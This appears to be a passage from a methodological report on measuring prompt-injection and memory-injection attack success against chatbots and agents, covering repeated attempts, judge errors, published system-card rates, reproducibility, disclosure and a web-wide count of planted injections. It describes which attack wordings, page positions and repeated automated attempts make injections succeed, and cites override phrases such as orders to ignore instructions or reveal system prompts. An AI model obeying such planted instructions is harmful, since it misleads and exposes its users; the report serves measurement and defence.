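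A measured success rate estimates some true probability, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical study that compares survival two years after a new treatment with survival three years after the old one. With more patients, the researchers would know both figures more precisely, but they still couldn't tell which treatment was better.

The paper sets two conditions for comparing success rates. Comparing the target quantities must make sense, and each measured rate must validly measure its own target quantity. A narrow confidence interval does not guarantee that either condition is met.

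In an attack test, four choices determine the target quantity: the goals, the conditions, the success rule and the way the tester combines attempts.

The goals of a jailbreak test are the forbidden requests, and the goals of a memory injection test are the false entries to plant. Claude and ChatGPT had identical live totals, but these covered different mixes of behaviour and action goals.

The conditions cover how the tester sets up the target and what the attacker knows and can do. In a memory test, they include whether the injected text arrives on a web page or in an uploaded file, what the user asks, and whether the attacker has practiced on the same product.

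The success rule defines what must happen for an attack to count as successful. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false preference, but far fewer of them later changed an answer. Two testers could therefore report very different success rates for the same model and attack if one counted saved preferences and the other counted changed answers.

The last choice is whether to report a rate per attempt or per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often leave this unclear. Some use "Top-1" for a rate that counts a goal as met if any attempt works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best wording across all goals.

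The goals also have to be what the tester claims they are. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests that they described as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many didn't violate any reasonable reading of those policies, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation. A model isn't unsafe for answering the harmless requests, but each answer raises its attack success rate. A memory tester would make the same mistake if her list of "false" entries included a note that Mina had read about roses.

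Two products can sometimes be validly compared using different procedures, and using the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different materials in English and French. Similarly, a tester needs the same definition of a false memory for Claude and ChatGPT but may have to check for one differently. The tester might read Claude's list of topics, but need to ask a question in a new conversation to check a version of ChatGPT that shows only a summary.

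None of this applies to red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) that only looks for examples. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such work can provide an "existence proof" without measuring anything. Rehberger's demonstrations needed a target quantity only when somebody tried to turn them into a ranking.

### One attempt or several

The one-shot rate is the probability p that a single attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds, the any-of-k rate, is therefore

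1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Over 392 attempts, that chance rises to 98%.

The main case in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is a jailbreak by Huang and colleagues that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. For GCG, they generated one response per request. For their own method, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one to judge. The 89% is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the success rate for a single response.

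This doesn't show that GCG is the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would use 392 of the 500 strings GCG produces during its search and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition can achieve without any jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had given each jailbreak method about 50 attempts per request but tried the plain requests only once, and 31% of those succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times each, with its responses set to be highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the original study.

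The two figures come from different judges, and Llama 2 is an old model. Many of the requests were harmless, so the 83% is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. The 83% is still good evidence that repetition could explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage.

The formula assumes every goal is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose chatbot A saves each planted entry on 2% of attempts, while chatbot B always saves one entry in 20 and never saves the others. On a single attempt, B is more vulnerable, at 5% against 2%. After 50 attempts at each entry, A has saved about 64% of the entries at least once, and B has still saved only 5%. Switching from the single-attempt rate to the rate over repeated attempts can reverse the ranking.

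Published results for Claude show how much goals differ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of Opus 4.5 by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares the reported any-of-k rates with the rates calculated from the reported one-shot rates using the formula.

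| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed (k) | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every reported rate is lower than the formula's, and the gap is widest for the largest numbers of attempts. This is probably because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. When attempts are independent, putting the average one-shot rate into the formula gives the highest any-of-k rate possible for that average, but an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed it.

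Chouldechova and colleagues require comparable target quantities for any meaningful comparison, which is slightly too strict. For the same goals and attack, a chatbot's any-of-k rate can't be lower than its one-shot rate. If one chatbot has a one-shot rate of 30% and another has an any-of-ten rate of 20% in an otherwise identical test, the second chatbot's one-shot rate is at most 20%, so the first is more vulnerable to a single attempt. When the any-of-k rate is the higher one, as in the GCG case, the two rates don't show which chatbot is more vulnerable to a single attempt.

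### Errors by the judge

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, missing real successes and counting failures as successes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts (the true positive rate), and FPR the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes (the false positive rate). The average measured rate is then

E(rate) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

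Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates average 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system.

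Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Human testers can make the same errors. Suppose that a tester counts any "Memory updated" notice as a success, without opening the entry. Two chatbots each save the planted entry in 20% of trials and always show a notice when they do. In the remaining trials, the first chatbot saves something harmless 40% of the time and the second does so 5% of the time. The tester's average results are

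0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 52%

0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 24%

The first chatbot seems more than twice as vulnerable only because it saves more memories. Counting notices can also understate vulnerability, since a product that builds its memories in the background may save the false entry without showing a notice.

If the tester knows both error rates, she can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

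α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first chatbot, this gives (0.52 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 20%. She can estimate the false positive rate from her control pages if the hidden instruction doesn't change how often the chatbot saves other things. Subtracting the control rate from the attack rate would give 12%, which is too low. The best remedy, however, is to read each entry.

### The rates that developers publish

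AI companies now report prompt injection success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In these tests, the attacker typically tries to make an agent do something harmful, such as steal data or make unauthorised payments. The rates therefore can't serve as a baseline for a memory injection test, but they show how hard it is to compare rates from different sources.

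OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two very different attack success rates for the same model. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, so attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time. On 1,810 attacks from a public competition run by Gray Swan, the estimated rate was 8.5%. The internal figure is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's allows 15 attempts per scenario. The attacks also differ, because the internal test uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so the internal result is probably weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

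The Gray Swan success rates for Astra and Claude Opus 5 may not be directly comparable, even though both allow 15 attempts. The rates are 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reports 20.0% and OpenAI reports 27.0%, so something other than the number of attempts must have differed, perhaps the selection of attacks, the safeguards or the version of the model. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

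Opus 5 probably resisted these attacks better than Astra, because a fourfold difference is much larger than the discrepancy for Sol. Showing that it is four times as robust would require running both models in the same test. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol (8.5% against 27.0%) and Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 (2.0% against 5.5%) are sounder, because each uses the same benchmark for both models.

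Safeguards can affect the success rate more than the model does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in browser tests of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Someone testing the live product by hand can't switch the safeguards off, so she should compare her result with the 0.5%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. This is consistent with the 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark, which also covers coding and other tools.

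In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI tested Beam, its first openly downloadable model, and ten other models with a single fixed attack in its own harness. On one set of tasks, with 949 trials per model, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time on Beam and 3.0% on Meta's Muse Glimmer. On another set, with 560 trials, it succeeded 3.6% of the time on Beam and 17.0% on Muse Glimmer. A tester who used only the first set would have missed this large difference, even with the same attack and harness.

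Reflection AI warns against comparing these figures with published results for the benchmarks it adapted, because it replaced their harnesses with its own. The harness clearly affects the results. When Reflection added a short policy to the developer's instructions telling the agent to ignore commands in outside text, the attack success rate for another model, Inkling 1T, fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on the first set.

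A low rate can also mean that the agent does very little. Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of 4.6% on the second set, but completed only 21.7% of the ordinary tasks without an attack. Reflection notes that its low rates are partly due to a failure to act at all. A chatbot that rarely saves memories would look secure for the same reason. A memory tester can check for this by openly asking the chatbot to remember something harmless in a few separate trials.

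Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario and uses some techniques learned from real attacks. Reflection reports the share of attempts that succeeded separately from the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Individual injections rarely worked, but repeated attempts could still find a working attack in most scenarios. The rate per attempt is low partly because Shade deliberately tries many different approaches, many of which fail, so it depends on how the attacker searches as well as on the model.

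Reflection advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained the prompt injection attacker against Claude models. Its attacks may be less effective on Beam simply because they suit Claude better. Pulipaka and colleagues also chose the attack wording for their simulations by its success on two older Claude models. That choice probably worked against Claude, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had the lowest write rates of the six models, so the choice of wording is less likely to explain Claude's advantage.

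### Choosing the rate for the question

For a page planted to reach many people, the one-shot rate is usually the useful one. If 10,000 people's chatbots each read the Tansy Lane page once and the one-shot rate is 1%, about 100 of them will save the false entry. The any-of-10,000 rate is practically 100%, but it shows only that somebody will be affected. The one-shot rate has to be an average over the requests real readers make, because some will ask for a summary and others a specific question.

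When an attacker keeps targeting the same person, the relevant measure is the any-of-k rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If someone sends Mina a new hostile document every week for a year and each has a 1% chance of working, that rate is 1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%. The right k is the number of attempts this attacker would really get, which may be far fewer than the 200 in an automated test. The attacker also usually can't see Mina's memory list, so he has little opportunity to learn from his failures.

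The owner of Tansy Lane can practise on his own chatbot account. Suppose he tries 50 wordings there and publishes the most successful one. His readers' chatbots then encounter only that wording, usually once, so the best measure of the readers' risk is how often it succeeds on a single attempt in new trials. The average success rate across all 50 wordings would probably understate that risk, and the chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds would overstate it.

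The choice of rate also affects the design of a manual test. Trying 25 different texts once each is a good way to estimate a one-shot rate, but it can't show how often an attacker would plant a particular entry within five attempts. For that, the tester needs at least five attempts at each entry. If she makes n attempts at one entry and s of them succeed, she can estimate the any-of-k rate as

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

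where the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in ten attempts, the any-of-five rate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. She then averages the results over all the entries.

Readers can convert a tester's results from one success rate to the other only if she identifies the goal of each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not sufficient.

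## Reproducing a result on a product that keeps changing

Microsoft wrote that some reported Copilot behaviours "could no longer be reproduced", but it didn't name the behaviours or say how many times anyone had retried them. It had just described new defences, so readers will probably assume that it had fixed the problems.

Reproducing a result can mean at least three things. A tester can repeat a trial immediately with the same page and account, repeat the whole study months later, or look for the same effect with other attack texts and accounts. An attack can be reproducible in one of these senses but not another, because each kind of repetition changes different conditions.

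### Repeating the same trial

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output. Consumer chatbots don't offer users this setting, and even researchers who can set it to zero don't always get the same output.

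Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, attacked AI agents in 20 scenarios with the temperature at zero. In one scenario, the agent answered the user without calling any tools, so it never read the injected instruction. In a second run, the agent made three tool calls in the same scenario, read the instruction and ignored it. Rashidi had lowered the limit on the agent's turns from five to three for the second run, but a lower limit can't explain the extra tool calls. Because the attack failed both times, this change in behaviour did not affect the success rate, which was 12 out of 20 in both runs.

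An attack's measured success rate on a live chatbot will vary by chance, even if the product doesn't change and the testers make no mistakes. If an attack has a true success rate of 80% and two testers each try it 25 times on the same afternoon, their success counts will differ by three or more over a third of the time.

### What changes between two dates

When a tester repeats a study months later, the product may have changed. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security, from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

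Evertz and colleagues found model ambiguity, one of their nine pitfalls, in more than a fifth of the papers they reviewed. A single model name can refer to several internal versions, and developers often mention minor updates only in a changelog. In their own experiments, the choice of snapshot (a fixed version of a model) affected how well the model resisted jailbreaks. They advise researchers to report the exact snapshot or at least the date of access, though someone testing a consumer chatbot usually has only the date.

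Even the exact model snapshot would not be enough to reproduce a result, because a provider can change the harness without changing the model. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the harness's effect by putting three models into reconstructions of three providers' harnesses. Each swap changed the system prompt, the name given to the model, the memory tool, the place where memories appear and the format of uploaded documents. The table gives the share of 100 cases in which the model saved the false entry.

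| Model | ChatGPT-style harness | Claude-style harness | Gemini-style harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

When each model ran in its own provider's harness, Claude's rate was 44 percentage points below Gemini's. The gap fell to 21 points in the ChatGPT-style harness, so Claude's harness seems to account for much of its advantage. The model also contributes, since in that same harness Claude saved 56% of the action goals, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini.

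The researchers changed every part of the harness at once, so they can't say which part mattered most. An ordinary update probably changes much less than a swap between providers. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI could take GPT-5.5 from saving nearly every planted entry to saving almost none without changing the model or its name in the menu. Two testers could then correctly report opposite results for "GPT-5.5".

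Companies also release updates to users at different times, as OpenAI did with its new memory system, so a tester in Germany who fails to reproduce an American result may be testing an older version.

### Other texts and accounts

A result can repeat reliably and still apply only to the text that was tested, though some changes to a test make little difference. Pulipaka and colleagues put their English attack into 200 documents in 20 other languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false entry for 66.0% of these documents and Kimi K2.6 for 87.5%, compared with 64.2% and 95.0% for behaviour goals in English documents.

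Other changes that seem just as harmless, such as moving the attack text within a document, can make an attack stop working. In a test on Kimi with a defence in place, the attack planted 61% of false behaviour entries from a quarter of the way through the document, but only 6% from the very beginning and 3% from the very end. Someone who copied the attack text correctly but pasted it at the bottom of the page could easily conclude that the original finding was wrong.

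An injection's wording also affects its success. In Rashidi's tests on GPT-4o mini, a plainly worded instruction succeeded in 5 of 20 scenarios, and one that gave the agent a new role succeeded in 15. Rashidi describes the differences between styles as not statistically significant, but compared each style only with one that claimed authority. Comparing the plain and new-role styles directly with Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.004, which remains significant after the strictest correction for the six possible pairs of styles.

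The effect of an account's history is harder to predict. When Claude managed its own memory, it saved somewhat fewer false behaviour entries for simulated users who already had memories than for those who had none. With an external manager and action goals, more entries were saved for users with memories (9 in 200 attempts) than for users without (2 in 200). The second difference could be due to chance, but Pulipaka and colleagues also found no consistent direction across models. A tester who wants to claim that an attack works on ordinary users therefore needs to try it on accounts with different histories.

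### Why a failed replication is ambiguous

When a second tester can't reproduce a memory injection, the provider may have fixed the problem, she may have been unlucky, or the original success may have had nothing to do with the attack.

Bad luck is more likely than it sounds. If an attack works 40% of the time, the probability that it fails five times in a row is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

So if many people each tried an unfixed attack five times, about 8% of them would see only failures. How strongly those failures suggest a fix depends on how likely a fix was beforehand. Suppose the tester thought there was a 30% chance that the provider had blocked the attack completely, and that otherwise nothing had changed. After five failures, the probability of a fix is

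0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.078) ≈ 0.85

If she had started at 5%, it would be only about 40%.

These figures hold only if the original rate was 40%. If the first tester had seen two successes in five attempts, the exact 95% interval for that rate would run from 5% to 85%. At a true rate of 10%, five failures in a row would happen 59% of the time, so the second result would hardly conflict with the first.

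More trials help, but they may not rule out a partial fix. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time would fail ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time, but one that the provider had reduced to a 5% success rate would do so about 60% of the time.

A staged rollout can make five failures far more likely. If a new filter has reached half of all accounts and always blocks the attack there, and the attack works 80% of the time on the rest, the average success rate is still 40%. But a tester who runs all five trials on one account has about a 50% chance of seeing only failures, because half of all accounts have the filter. Spreading the trials over several accounts, ideally on different plans, would make such a misleading result much less likely.

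An apparent fix may also apply to only one wording, as Rehberger found with ChatGPT's browsing tool.

### A dated series with a control attack

A tester can tell these explanations apart much better if she repeats a small test at regular intervals, starting while the attack still works. Each time, she also runs a differently worded control attack that has worked reliably on the same product. She includes some harmless pages and, at the end, openly asks the chatbot to remember a harmless fact. If the main attack stops working, the other results help her work out why.

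| Control attack | Open request to remember | Likely explanation for the main attack's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | A change that affects the main attack in particular |
| Fails | Works | A broader defence, or the chatbot no longer reads the pages |
| Fails | Fails | A problem with the memory feature or the account |

Suppose she runs ten trials of each attack every week on the Tansy Lane page. The main attack succeeds 4, 5 and 3 times in the first three weeks, then 0, 1 and 0 times in the next three. The control attack succeeds in 26 of 30 trials in the first half and 25 of 30 in the second, so her accounts and pages still work. Fisher's test comparing 12 of 30 with 1 of 30 gives p ≈ 0.001. She chose the dividing line after seeing the results, and she could have put it in five places. Multiplying p by five as a cautious correction gives about 0.005, which is still small enough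 to make luck a poor explanation.

If none of the harmless pages produced a Tansy Lane entry in the first three weeks, the early successes were almost certainly real.

The tester can't tell from the series whether the provider meant to stop the attack. An engineer might have changed how the chatbot reads web pages for an unrelated reason, and a later update might undo the change. But the tester can date the change to within a week, compare that date with the provider's release notes, and ask the provider a specific question.

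With ten harmless pages a week included, the series takes about two and a half hours a week at five minutes per trial. It also has to begin before the change. Someone trying to reproduce another person's year-old finding can't go back and run the first three weeks, so she depends on the original tester's records.

### What to record

A good record lets a stranger rerun each trial and judge the result. For a manual test of memory injection, it should include the following.

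| Record | Use in a later replication |
|---|---|
| Date, time and time zone | Comparing the trial with known updates |
| Plan, country and account | Checking for a staged rollout |
| Displayed model name and app version | Narrowing down which system answered |
| Settings for memory, web search and temporary chats | Ruling out a disabled feature |
| Saved memories and old chats before and after | Showing that the entry was new |
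| Full page, including the position of the hidden line | Rebuilding the same attack |
| User's exact request and the full transcript | Applying a different rule for success |
| Server log of visits to the page | Checking whether the chatbot fetched the page |
| Result and reason for every attempt | Finding excluded or missing trials |

Rashidi used a program to keep a similar record. Each trial has its own row, which lists every step the agent took, the verdict, the reason for it, and a timestamp in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Rashidi did not filter or select the trials.

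All 20 attacks on Claude Haiku failed when the injected instruction was placed in the first tool's output. But according to the record of steps, the agent never called a tool in 9 of the 20, so it never saw the instruction. Only the other 11 are evidence that Haiku resists such attacks. A later version that calls tools more often would see more of the injected instructions, so its results might differ even if its resistance had not changed.

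Trial-by-trial records also help readers resolve mistakes in a paper. A diagram in Rashidi's paper gives the success rate with a limit of three turns as 10%, but the results table gives 60%. The text supports the table, and anyone with the raw files could quickly check which figure is right. Rashidi plans to release them when the paper is accepted.

### Bug bounty thresholds

A company that pays for reports of prompt injection has to decide how reliably an attack must work. OpenAI set its threshold at 50%, but its announcement doesn't specify how many attempts that rate is measured over, or whether the attack has to work on more than one account. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that any victim account must be a test account belonging to the researcher.

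The threshold has a practical advantage. If an attack works half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. If it works 5% of the time, she would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance.

But a threshold is a poor measure of danger. If a page planted a false entry 40% of the time and 10,000 people's chatbots read it, about 4,000 would save the entry, even though the attack's success rate is below OpenAI's limit. Small tests also often misclassify attacks whose true success rate is near the limit. If OpenAI tried each reported attack ten times and accepted those that succeeded at least five times, an attack with a true rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. The product might also change between the report and the check, and then the researcher's dated record would be the only evidence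 that the attack had once qualified.

OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used a different rule. It offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. This was a demanding test of breadth, since one prompt had to work on every question. How strictly it tested reliability depended on how many retries were allowed. A prompt with a 90% chance of success on each question would get through all ten in a single pass only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but would almost certainly succeed with several attempts at each question.

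### Publishing the attack text

Other people can't repeat a test exactly without the attack text. They also need it to check whether a fix works, as Tenable did when it found that OpenAI's fix for a link that submitted prompts was incomplete. But a working text can also help attackers, especially if they can insert any false memory without changing the rest.

Pulipaka and colleagues printed the wording they used in their main experiments. They argue that attackers could plausibly develop similar methods on their own, and that studying the risk helps developers build defences. In their ethics statement, they say they checked support channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share their findings, but they don't say whether any company replied or fixed anything. Their argument is strongest for simple attacks that many people could write, and weaker for text produced by a long automated search,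 because publishing that text saves attackers the search.

Microsoft published examples of promotional memory injections, with the companies' names removed, and search terms that security teams could use to find others. The examples helped defenders recognise attacks already in use. Publishing them carried little risk because the originals were already in public links and anyone could download a tool for making more.

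A tester who finds a new attack that works on a live product can reasonably give the full text to the provider first and withhold it from the public for a fixed period. If she waited for a complete fix, she might never publish the text, since developers may never fully solve prompt injection. In the meantime, she can publish the success rate, the conditions and a general description of the method. She can also publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. When she releases the text, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the one she tested.

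Publishing an injection text also affects later replications, because the provider can block that exact wording or train the model on it. If the text fails a year later, the failure may show only that the provider responded to the publication. A tester who plans to repeat the study can keep a few tested variants private and run them alongside the published text. If the published text fails and the private variants still work, the provider has probably blocked the wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

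## Counting injected instructions on the public web

In nearly all the tests described so far, the researchers planted the instructions themselves. Learning how often other people plant them requires searching the web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026).

### How the search worked

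Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. The researchers processed about half of its October 2025 release, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is the server named in a web address). To find servers that Common Crawl might have missed, they also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan numerical addresses for internet-facing computers.

The researchers searched for fixed phrases because running a detection model over more than a billion pages would have cost too much. They collected known wordings from research papers, blogs and industry reports, then swapped in synonyms, which gave them 3,963 phrases. These included orders to ignore earlier instructions, take on a new role or reveal hidden information.

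The search produced 31,206 matches, many of them false alarms because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped matches that shared the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn the common kinds of false alarm, and gave closely similar matches the same label. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, gave priority to hidden text, and read whatever remained one by one. They counted a match if it worked as an instruction to a model rather than just discussing such instructions.

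This left 15,387 confirmed injections, about half of the matches. The share of matches confirmed was 43% for Common Crawl and nearly 100% for the other two sources.

The researchers gave matches in HTTP headers much less scrutiny. HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page, and browsers don't display them. The researchers accepted every header match as genuine because a standard header would be very unlikely to contain such a phrase. That is reasonable, but it means they confirmed 7,887 of the 15,387 injections by a general rule.

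Two reviewers did the manual work, each on a separate part of the data. To test whether they were applying the same standard, they cross-checked 200 entries from each part and settled disagreements by discussion. They don't report how often they disagreed. If the rate was 5%, roughly 1,500 of the 31,206 labels might be open to dispute, rising to nearly 8,000 if it was 25%.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of pages read by a deployed browser agent, found an even higher rate of false alarms. The agent's classifier and phrase rules had flagged about 1.09 million different pages, but when three language models judged them, only 5.3% contained an instruction meant to redirect the agent.

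### Pages and hosts

Only the Common Crawl results can be turned into rates, because the researchers queried Censys and Shodan for the phrases directly and have no count of the pages without them. For Common Crawl, the rates are

9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million addresses

285 / 24.8 million ≈ 11 hosts per million

The first rate is the chance that a randomly chosen page contains a confirmed injection, and the second is the chance that a randomly chosen host has one on any of its pages. The two rates can differ widely because a site owner can add the same line to every page at once. Affected hosts averaged 34 affected pages each. Across all three sources, one request for a story appeared in the same wording on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts.

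Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had written each injection in Common Crawl.

| Author | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner or operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone publishing through the site, such as an employer posting a job | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| User leaving a comment or forum post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Counting hosts rather than pages gives a better estimate of how many site owners decided to plant injections. For job adverts, the page count is better because many unrelated employers may publish on one host. Users wrote fewer than 2% of the injections, but these appeared on 28% of the affected hosts.

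Host counts can mislead too. In the combined data, one instruction, to repeat a fixed string endlessly, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, and a header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017. These are probably the same injections, and they may come from a single operator or piece of software, which would then account for about half of the affected hosts.

Neither rate measures exposure, because chatbots open pages that answer a user's question, not a random sample of the web. If Mina's chatbot did open 20 random pages a day from the crawl, it would meet one of these injections about once every 17 years. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, which suggests that exposure could be even rarer. But some attackers work to get their pages read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns in which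 attackers first pushed their sites up the search results.

The counts also come from a single month. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. This figure covers only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it doesn't show how many other pages had one that was removed before then. When the researchers rechecked the injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third had disappeared.

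### What the injections were for

The table gives the aims of the injections from all three sources. An injection can have several aims, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Typical instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Produce random numbers or endless text | 8,894 (58%) | 1,864 |
| Content protection | Don't copy this page or train on it | 4,093 (27%) | 1,795 |
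| Bot detection | Include a given phrase that reveals an automated reply | 3,096 (20%) | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 (17%) | 121 |
| Reputation | Promote a product or give only positive reviews | 1,521 (10%) | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys | 13 (0.1%) | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two overlap. One of their examples is a demand for random numbers followed by legal terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Whoever wrote it was probably trying to keep scrapers away. The researchers concluded that crawlers and scrapers were the main targets, so most of these injections were not aimed at someone like Mina.

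The Tansy Lane page would belong in the study's reputation category. One host supplied 541 of the 1,521 injections in that category, all telling models to treat its pages as the authoritative source and cite them. None of the study's categories covers saving an entry in a chatbot's memory. The crawl is therefore good evidence that people plant promotional instructions on web pages, but it provides no direct evidence that they use pages for memory injection.

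Most of the injections were copies or slight variations of a few wordings. They fell into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a demand for random numbers, accounted for 23%, while 144 templates appeared only once. Because of this copying, the 9,676 pages are far from independent, and a binomial interval around the rate of 8 per million would be much too narrow.

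### Whether injections found on the web work

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injection texts, drawn at random, with one page for each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read each reply to check whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model returned an error |
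|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the injections succeeded in 81 trials (1.6%). The highest rate was 8.0%, for the three smallest models on plain text. The researchers attribute this to plain text removing the signs that an instruction was hidden, which leads the model to treat it as ordinary content. Most errors came from pages that were too long for the model. These errors count as failed attacks, but excluding them would raise the rates only slightly, to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses.

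The plain-text rate may also be too low because plain text extracted from a page doesn't include the server's headers. The researchers don't say how many of the 100 injections came from headers. If 30 did, the injection was missing from 30% of the plain-text trials, and the success rate in the others was about 5.6%.

These rates are far below those for optimised laboratory attacks, even on the same model. Two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, together followed an injection in 5 of 800 trials, so GPT-5.4's rate was at most 5 in 400 (1.25%). In Pulipaka and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.4 saved 99.4% of the false preferences injected by the search-optimised attack.

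Crude wording could explain most of this gap, since the simpler attack in those simulations worked only 3.0% of the time on GPT-5.4. The tasks and success criteria also differed. A model has to visibly abandon the summary to follow a demand for random numbers, but a memory injection can succeed while the user still gets a normal summary, as Mina did.

Chen and colleagues tested how changing an injection affects its success when the task and the success rule stay the same. They ran seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks from their collection, in which most injections came from real websites. The unchanged injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.49–4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised the injections in response to failed attempts, with up to 64 attempts per task, and succeeded in 31–95% of tasks.

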